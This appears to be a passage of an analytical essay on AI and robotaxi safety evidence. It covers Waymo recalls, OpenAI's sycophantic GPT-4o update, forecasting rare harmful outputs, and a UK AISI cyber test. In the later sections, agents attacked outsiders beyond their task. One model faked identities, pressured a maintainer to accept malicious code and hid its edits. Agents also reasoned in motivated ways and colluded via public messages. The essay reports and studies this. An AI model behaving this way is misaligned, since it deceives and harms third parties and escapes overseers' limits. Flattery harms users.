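without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. They worked out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles.

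Waymo has almost reached the first of these distances. Its cars averaged more than 3 million miles a week between July 2025 and June 2026. At that pace, they would need almost another 50 years to reach the second, or less if the fleet keeps growing.

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but this is only weak evidence of a lower fatal crash rate. On the same kinds of streets, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than RAND's figure partly because it counts each driver in a crash.) At that rate, human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, and would have none about one time in three.

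They would have expected about six over 271 million miles. Waymo's comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together, and the answer depends on how many of its about three crashes in that category were fatal.

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Chance that average human drivers would have had so few |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| One | 2% |
| Two | 6% |
| Three | 15% |

A record of zero or one fatal crashes would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer such crashes than human drivers are, but a record of three would be consistent with no difference. The much stronger result for serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but it is not a measurement of deaths.

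### Passing school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended, and wait until the signals end, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo gives its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency that handles vehicle recalls. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then classified themselves as blocking a bus and moved off to make room while the bus's lights were still flashing. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles before this release, so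 those miles did not test the new software.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case, on 22 September. The public learned of the problem that month, when a local television station aired a video of a car driving around a bus in Atlanta, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of it the same way. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its investigation on 17 October, lists one media report and no crashes. The agency thought earlier incidents likely, based on its discussions with Waymo and the roughly 2 million miles the cars were driving each week.

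In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and traced the cause. They changed the software to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way, and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The engineers found the fault by counting events, but they needed to know something about how the software worked to fix it.

*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the regulator to Waymo, records that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November and had asked the company to stop driving when children are picked up and dropped off. This was a simpler request, because a clock and a map are enough to enforce such a limit. The recall Waymo filed on 10 December, covering 3,067 cars, lists only the software change.

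The violations continued, and by mid-January the district had counted 24, the latest on 12 January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the 12 January case, in which an empty Waymo car met an oncoming school bus just before eight in the morning. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without injuring anyone.

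In this case the car behaved correctly until a remote assistant gave it false information. Remote assistants are a safeguard, but they also make errors. Waymo's crash figures cover the cars and their assistants together, so they do not show how often the assistants answer wrongly. The safety board has not yet determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents.

Six vehicles passed that bus, five of them driven by people. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. The robotaxis may not have been doing badly compared with the average driver, but every one of these cases broke the law. Waymo can also correct a mistake across its whole fleet, which nobody can do with human drivers.

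### Did the bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified took place after November 2025, when Waymo had finished updating the fleet (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*).

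The incidents after the update show that it did not solve the whole problem, but it may still have made them less frequent, because the period before it was short. Suppose there were 30 incidents in the two months before the update and 40 in the ten months after. The monthly rate would have fallen from 15 to 4, even though most of the incidents came after the update. To judge the update, the regulator needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. It also needs the cause of each incident, since the update could not have stopped a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer.

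### Why the crash rate stayed the same

No crash rate could have revealed this fault in time. Waymo's filing reports 12 citations and no collisions. Suppose the cars illegally passed 50 buses in the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November, and that one such pass in a hundred ends in a collision. That would add half a crash on average, and the victim could be a child. At 2 million miles a week and the rate IIHS found, the fleet would have had about 23 other police-reportable crashes over the same period, so the increase would be far too small to notice.

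Crash reports can prompt regulators to act, but only after a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo had to report the crash, and its report prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 28 January (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and drove in instead of stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the fault as slowing without stopping on faster roads.

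The same day, before it had a software fix, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to stop them driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The advantage of the restriction is that the car doesn't have to judge the water correctly, but it still depends on the forecast and on knowing which roads flood, so a sudden storm or a blocked drain could still put a car in front of deep water.

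Waymo went beyond its April limits in May, when it paused service altogether in Atlanta and San Antonio because of concerns about flooded roads, according to Hawkins in *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns*. Waymo did not yet have a permanent fix when NHTSA acknowledged the recall that month. NHTSA tells the company in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to file an amended report describing one.

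### Closed freeway lanes

The third fault appeared on freeways, which both crash comparisons leave out. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

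Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter to the company, lists the restriction as the interim remedy. Construction zones are a small and badly marked part of freeways, but Waymo gave up freeways as a whole because that restriction is easier to enforce than a ban on construction zones would be. A map shows whether a road is a freeway, but the car has to interpret cones and signs to recognise a closed lane, which it had failed to do.

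The permanent fix was new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. It started updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June.

The problem had returned by the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports that Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. In a separate incident, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

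This time a regulator, the California DMV, imposed the limit. It barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the company's driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the order will stand until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every other area too.

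Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 21 November 2026). Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already fixed when it filed. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November it had no permanent remedy. In the meantime the cars are staying off freeways, as they did before 2025.

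The June fix shows that a few months of ordinary driving can establish little about a rare situation. Cars encounter closed lanes much less often than open ones, so even a large number of freeway miles may contain few tests of the repair. Waymo could have counted the closures its cars encountered instead of the miles they drove. By the rule of three, 300 closures handled correctly would put the failure rate below 1 in 100, provided the closures differed enough to count as separate tests.

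### Gaps in the federal data

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports favourable results for Waymo but criticises the federal reporting system as inadequate for continuously monitoring growing driverless fleets.

One problem is delay. The study appeared in July 2026 but covers crashes only up to the end of 2024. By June 2026 Waymo had driven more than five times as far as the study covers. Much of the delay comes from the state of the records. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and the database does not mark which is the most complete. Nearly all the written accounts have passages blacked out, and some are blacked out entirely. "Minor damage" can mean a scratched bumper or something worse. Teoh and colleagues had to read the accounts by hand, which they call unsustainable as the number of accounts rises. A change to the reporting rules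 in June 2025 should help by excluding many trivial incidents.

The records can also leave it unclear who was driving. They cover crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, but do not show whether it was on at impact. They also do not distinguish between a remote employee who steers the car and one who only gives advice.

The largest gap in the data is mileage, which companies do not have to report. Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data. Nobody can convert that count into a rate for comparison with Waymo's 64, because Cruise did not publish its mileage. IIHS wants every company to report mileage by month, by location and by whether the car had a human driver.

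Better crash data would still omit the 12 bus citations and the autumn's 11 closed-lane incidents, because none involved a collision. To catch such faults early, a regulator would need reports of traffic violations, along with how often the cars met the same situations and handled them properly. California has begun to collect part of this information. California Insider reports that the state's new rules allow the authorities to cite driverless vehicles for violations. Citations record violations even when nobody is hurt, but only those that someone saw.

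## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a general chatbot that passed its tests

Waymo could keep its cars off freeways while it repaired a fault, because a map shows where the freeways are. A general chatbot has no equivalent map, because people can ask it about anything and use the answers however they like. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. It had done well in the tests OpenAI ran before release, but OpenAI started to withdraw it four days after the release began.

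OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, describes the model's answers as overly supportive but disingenuous. Its follow-up of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that the model also endorsed harmful statements. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

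### How training favoured flattery

To turn a model trained on large amounts of text into a chatbot, OpenAI first trains it on good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

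The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It added that the ratings had probably increased the flattery further, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

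An invented example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training will favour flattery.

### What the tests measured

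| Check before release | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Good enough for release |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers disliked its tone and style, or felt that something was slightly off |
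| A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version | Thumbs up and down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured flattery, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests focused on people who set out to misuse the model, but flattery can harm sincere users.

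The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault because it relied partly on the same evidence as the training. A model rewarded for earning thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for users.

OpenAI chose to release the update with favourable automated tests and A/B results, although a few testers were uneasy about it. Willison considers this the biggest mistake, because the company trusted those results over its human testers. OpenAI also concluded that it had made the wrong decision. But the testers had not identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they feel uneasy about most releases, their unease would have been weak evidence at the time.

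### Withdrawal and repairs

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, staff watched how people used the new version and read their feedback, and by Sunday they could see that it was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's messages. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

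OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would add tests for flattery and treat behavioural faults, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It could also block a release on testers' judgement alone, even if the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even small updates with their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle.

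Of the three steps, characterisation failed. OpenAI measured many things about the model but not how much it flattered users, and it took their approval as a sign of quality. Monitoring caught the problem within days, but only after the update had reached everyone. The flattery was easy to detect because it showed up in ordinary conversations and users complained. A fault in one answer in 100,000 would have been much harder to notice.

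OpenAI had hardly attempted bounding. It wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that is a nuisance to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet can be dangerous to someone who is thinking of stopping their medication.

Nobody had to explain the network's inner workings to detect the fault or withdraw the update. OpenAI suggested a cause based on its knowledge of how it had changed the training. Outsiders did not have that knowledge.

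### Can a general chatbot have an operating envelope?

One answer is to set limits for each application instead of for the model. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, compares general models with aircraft. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf argues that general models have too many possible applications for their risks to be assessed without an operational design domain, so anyone who uses such a model should define a domain and assess the risks for each intended use.

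Khlaaf's domain has five parts: the application area, the people involved, the ways harm could arise (such as through training data or the user interface), the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these, list the hazards, and rate each one for severity and frequency. They then add safeguards and rate the hazards again. Khlaaf gives no method for estimating the frequencies and calls this an open problem for learned systems.

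The method might have helped OpenAI, because an assessor who listed "personal advice" as an application could have asked how the model would answer someone having a manic episode. Khlaaf also stresses that a system can do what its makers intended and still cause harm, which fits an assistant that OpenAI had trained partly to please users.

The main objection is that users do not keep to the list. Personal advice became a common use of ChatGPT even though OpenAI had not planned for it. A company can exclude medical or emotional advice in its terms of service, but a distressed person is unlikely to read them before typing. The limits work better for a product built on top of the model, such as the email sorter described earlier, which can only choose one of five labels.

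Engineers can also try to detect when a system leaves its limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. One type of claim it describes, called "envelope-constrained", is that the system is safe while it operates within a validated envelope and moves to a safe state if it detects behaviour outside that envelope. The system might stop, offer a reduced service or hand over to a person.

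Such a claim needs a detector, and in a chatbot the detector has to judge what a conversation means. When the signs it looks for are rare, most of its alarms can be false, as in screening for a rare disease. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about one message in 10,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 99% of these messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, then in a million messages it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about 1% of its alarms would be right.

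If every alarm ended the conversation or called in a person, the system would be unusable. False alarms do much less harm if the fallback is mild. OpenAI now transfers some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer, so a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer. The safety claim then depends on how well the second model behaves, which someone has to measure.

Some risks also become visible only over a long conversation. In May 2026 OpenAI called recognising them a difficult, long-term challenge, and its work on the problem at the time covered only self-harm and harm to others.

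Developers can more easily limit what a system is able to do. Lee and colleagues list claims about such limits, for example that a system handles only text or has no internet access. Developers can enforce these limits without interpreting the conversation, but they would not have helped in April 2025, because a model can flatter someone using only text.

A model can also change after a user has tested it. Suppose a clinic had tested ChatGPT in early April for writing letters to patients. For a few days in late April, until OpenAI restored the earlier version, its staff would have been using a model the clinic had not tested. Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI must therefore be updated continually, but they found that at most 10% of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring in use.

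### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

A developer that cannot list every use in advance can still sample the questions people ask. The sample will be far smaller than the traffic after release, and by the rule of three, a test of 1,000 questions with no failures cannot rule out hundreds of failures in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, presents a way to get more information from each question.

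A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one once. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability, p, that each test question produces a dangerous answer, either by asking the question many times or by calculating the probability of one particular dangerous answer directly from the model. A question with p = 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but it is much closer to failing than one with p = 1 in a billion.

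They then look at the worst questions. The worst of 1,000 questions will usually have a higher p than the worst of 100, and the method forecasts how that maximum keeps growing. It first converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the extreme scores follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that only one question in n exceeds, then for large n

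log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

where a and b are constants and a is negative. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to larger n. In terms of p, the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of questions divides −log p by the same amount.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the top 1% have a p of at least 1 in a million, and the single worst has a p of 1 in 10,000. Using logarithms to base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds. (Two points are enough for an illustration, though the real method uses ten.)

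| Number of questions | −log p of the worst question | Chance that the worst question gets a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | About 1 in 15 |

The first two rows come from the test and the others are forecasts. If people ask each of the 100,000 questions in a release once, the forecast probabilities add up to about a one-in-ten chance of at least one bad answer. Asking the original 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly have produced no bad answers.

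### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from up to 1,000 of these and compared the forecasts with the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests.

The forecasts of the worst question's p were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for an ordinary bell curve fitted to all the scores. The errors varied widely, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. With 900 test questions and a release of 90,000, 86% were. The method underestimated p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates matter more because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

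Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether the worst question would produce an answer containing the keyword more than half the time.

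The forecasts can fail if people ask different questions after release from those in the test, which is likely with attackers because they adapt when a request fails. The ten highest scores also depend on luck, and a small test may contain no questions from the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about 1,000 times as many questions as the test contained, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions. They believe the line would extend that far, but nobody has tested this.

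The method also needs a definition of the bad answer, so it could not have alerted OpenAI to flattery in April 2025 unless someone had already decided to measure flattery.

### People in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, although some people fell into more than one group. With the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI had reported in April, 0.07% would be 350,000 people and 0.15% would be 750,000.

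These figures describe users and do not show that the chatbot caused their distress. They are also uncertain, because the events are so rare that a small change in the detector can greatly change the count. The clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

OpenAI also compared an updated GPT-5 model with its predecessor on deliberately difficult test conversations and in real traffic. The table shows the reduction in answers that did not fully meet the company's standards.

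| Subject | Bad answers in the difficult tests, before and after | Fall in the tests | Estimated fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The tests correctly predicted an improvement in all three areas, but overstated its size in two. They could not predict how often bad answers would occur, because OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard conversations. The company says the tests' error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

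Its new flattery tests did about as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a flattery score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests with real users, flattery fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. But OpenAI had used flattery scores as a reward during training. If the same kind of scoring produced both sets of figures, any kind of flattery it failed to detect would be missing from both.

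All these measurements cover only the text of the conversation. OpenAI cannot see whether someone who received a bad answer later came to harm, and may first learn of it from a lawsuit. According to OpenAI, a court has brought together mental-health cases involving ChatGPT in a single proceeding in California.

### Replaying real conversations before release

OpenAI has since tried to predict actual rates of bad behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers compare with the share measured in real traffic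 after release. Using real conversations also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, a problem covered in the next section.

They studied four releases and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, they revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The table shows some of the 20 categories.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
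|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

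The forecast for tools was very good, since it predicted a threefold increase that nobody could have guessed from the previous model. The forecast in the last row was the worst of the 20, and the actual rate was 21 times the predicted one. Encouraging emotional reliance, one of the categories closest to flattery, was three times as common as predicted.

Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. Across the releases, when the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate on average as replaying conversations. The replays were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories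 whose rates changed substantially.

Most of the large errors arose because the tests did not reproduce the conditions of real use closely enough. The researchers estimate that if the tests had reproduced those conditions perfectly, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. They have since corrected what they suspect was the main mismatch.

People outside OpenAI can try the same method on public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts of which of two models would misbehave more were right about 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

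None of the 20 categories specifically covers flattery. A separate automated search looks for misbehaviour not on the list, and Williams and colleagues found that it would have revealed the false web searches before GPT-5.1 introduced them. The search might well have also detected an update that flattered users as openly as the one in April 2025, but one success with a fairly common fault is limited evidence for this.

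The method also examines only one new reply per conversation, so it can miss harm that builds up as a user and a model respond to each other. The sample leaves out business customers and people who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures: if a catastrophic answer occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

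## An AI agent in a UK cyber test: behaviour outside the intended limits

A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when someone acts on it, but an AI agent can run programs, visit websites and open accounts by itself, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents in one of its tests had been acting against people who had no part in the test.

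### Which limits held the agents

The test measured how well models can hack. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do.

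In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed in June, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes to the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the model's conduct as severely dishonest.

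| Intended limit | What held the agents to it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of AISI's other systems | Enforced: the agents ran in isolated virtual machines | No agent tried to break out |
| Attack only the simulated network | The task named the target, but nothing blocked other targets | Agents acted against outsiders in 10 runs |
| Use the internet only to get tools | Assumed: AISI neither told the agents this nor blocked other uses | Agents opened accounts and contacted strangers |
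| Do not deceive people | Assumed: AISI relied on the models' training | Mythos 5 posed as several people |

AISI enforced only one limit, and it was the only limit no agent challenged, so the incident is weak evidence of how strong that barrier is. For the other limits, AISI relied on alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. It had not been clear that earlier models needed an instruction to leave outsiders alone. A faulty prompt also contributed by leading the agent, in some runs, to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also targeted outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

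Anthropic had similar trouble with a limit that was stated but not enforced. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A false statement like this can be worse than none, since it gives the model a good reason to treat a real computer as part of the exercise.

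### How AISI found out, and what it changed

The agents' activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff started reading the agent's records within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. Nobody had been watching the test itself, and an agent using an ordinary connection might not have set off the alarm.

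Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included actions of this kind. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 36%. But they were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to reuse, and later agents found and used them. A fault that agents can pass to one another may appear in no runs for a while and then in many at once.

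AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had restricted the agents' internet access, added real-time monitors, and changed how it designs tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It could then resume most of its testing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low, and attributed its greater uncertainty to the recent incidents.

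### Replaying the attack

After the test was stopped, it was still unclear why Mythos 5 had attacked a stranger. During the test it had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it might have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack under altered conditions.

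Agents on long tasks run out of room for their history, so they occasionally summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced words that wrongly described people as simulated, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The model continued from this edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

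After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside the task, but it still attacked when it was working on the task. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 runs.

These replays are better evidence about causes than the original records because they are experiments in which only the summary changed between conditions. An explicit prohibition reduced the number of failures from 25 to three, which is far too large a fall to be chance, while facts about the victim made no difference that 25 runs could detect. The model kept attacking when it had the correct facts and could state them, so a simple mistake about who was real cannot explain its behaviour. The result also suggests that one more sentence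 in AISI's instructions might have prevented much of the trouble. That sentence would not have been a safe limit to rely on, because three failures in 25 runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The replays give less evidence about why the agent began, because each one starts with an attack already planned and ready to go. They measure whether a model will stop. The other models started from Mythos 5's plan rather than their own. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued even though, when asked, they answered that a real person would be harmed. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models still showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct, so the result for the others depends on the wording of the question.

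### Bad arguments that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial.

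All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, whereas careless reasoning would produce mistakes in both directions. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. They could not test this because they lacked details of the training. Their counts also rely on Claude Opus 5, which classified the models' output and was one of the models under study.

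The same team built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each had a target the model was allowed to attack and some third parties it was not.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to send malicious code to an outsider | Main reason models gave when they held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
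| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it predicted that the attack would fail, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might predict success. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. The 60% figure is not a forecast for ordinary use, because each scenario began with a history of failed attempts at a hard hacking challenge and the usual safeguards were off. AISI has no evidence on how far the result applies to other work.

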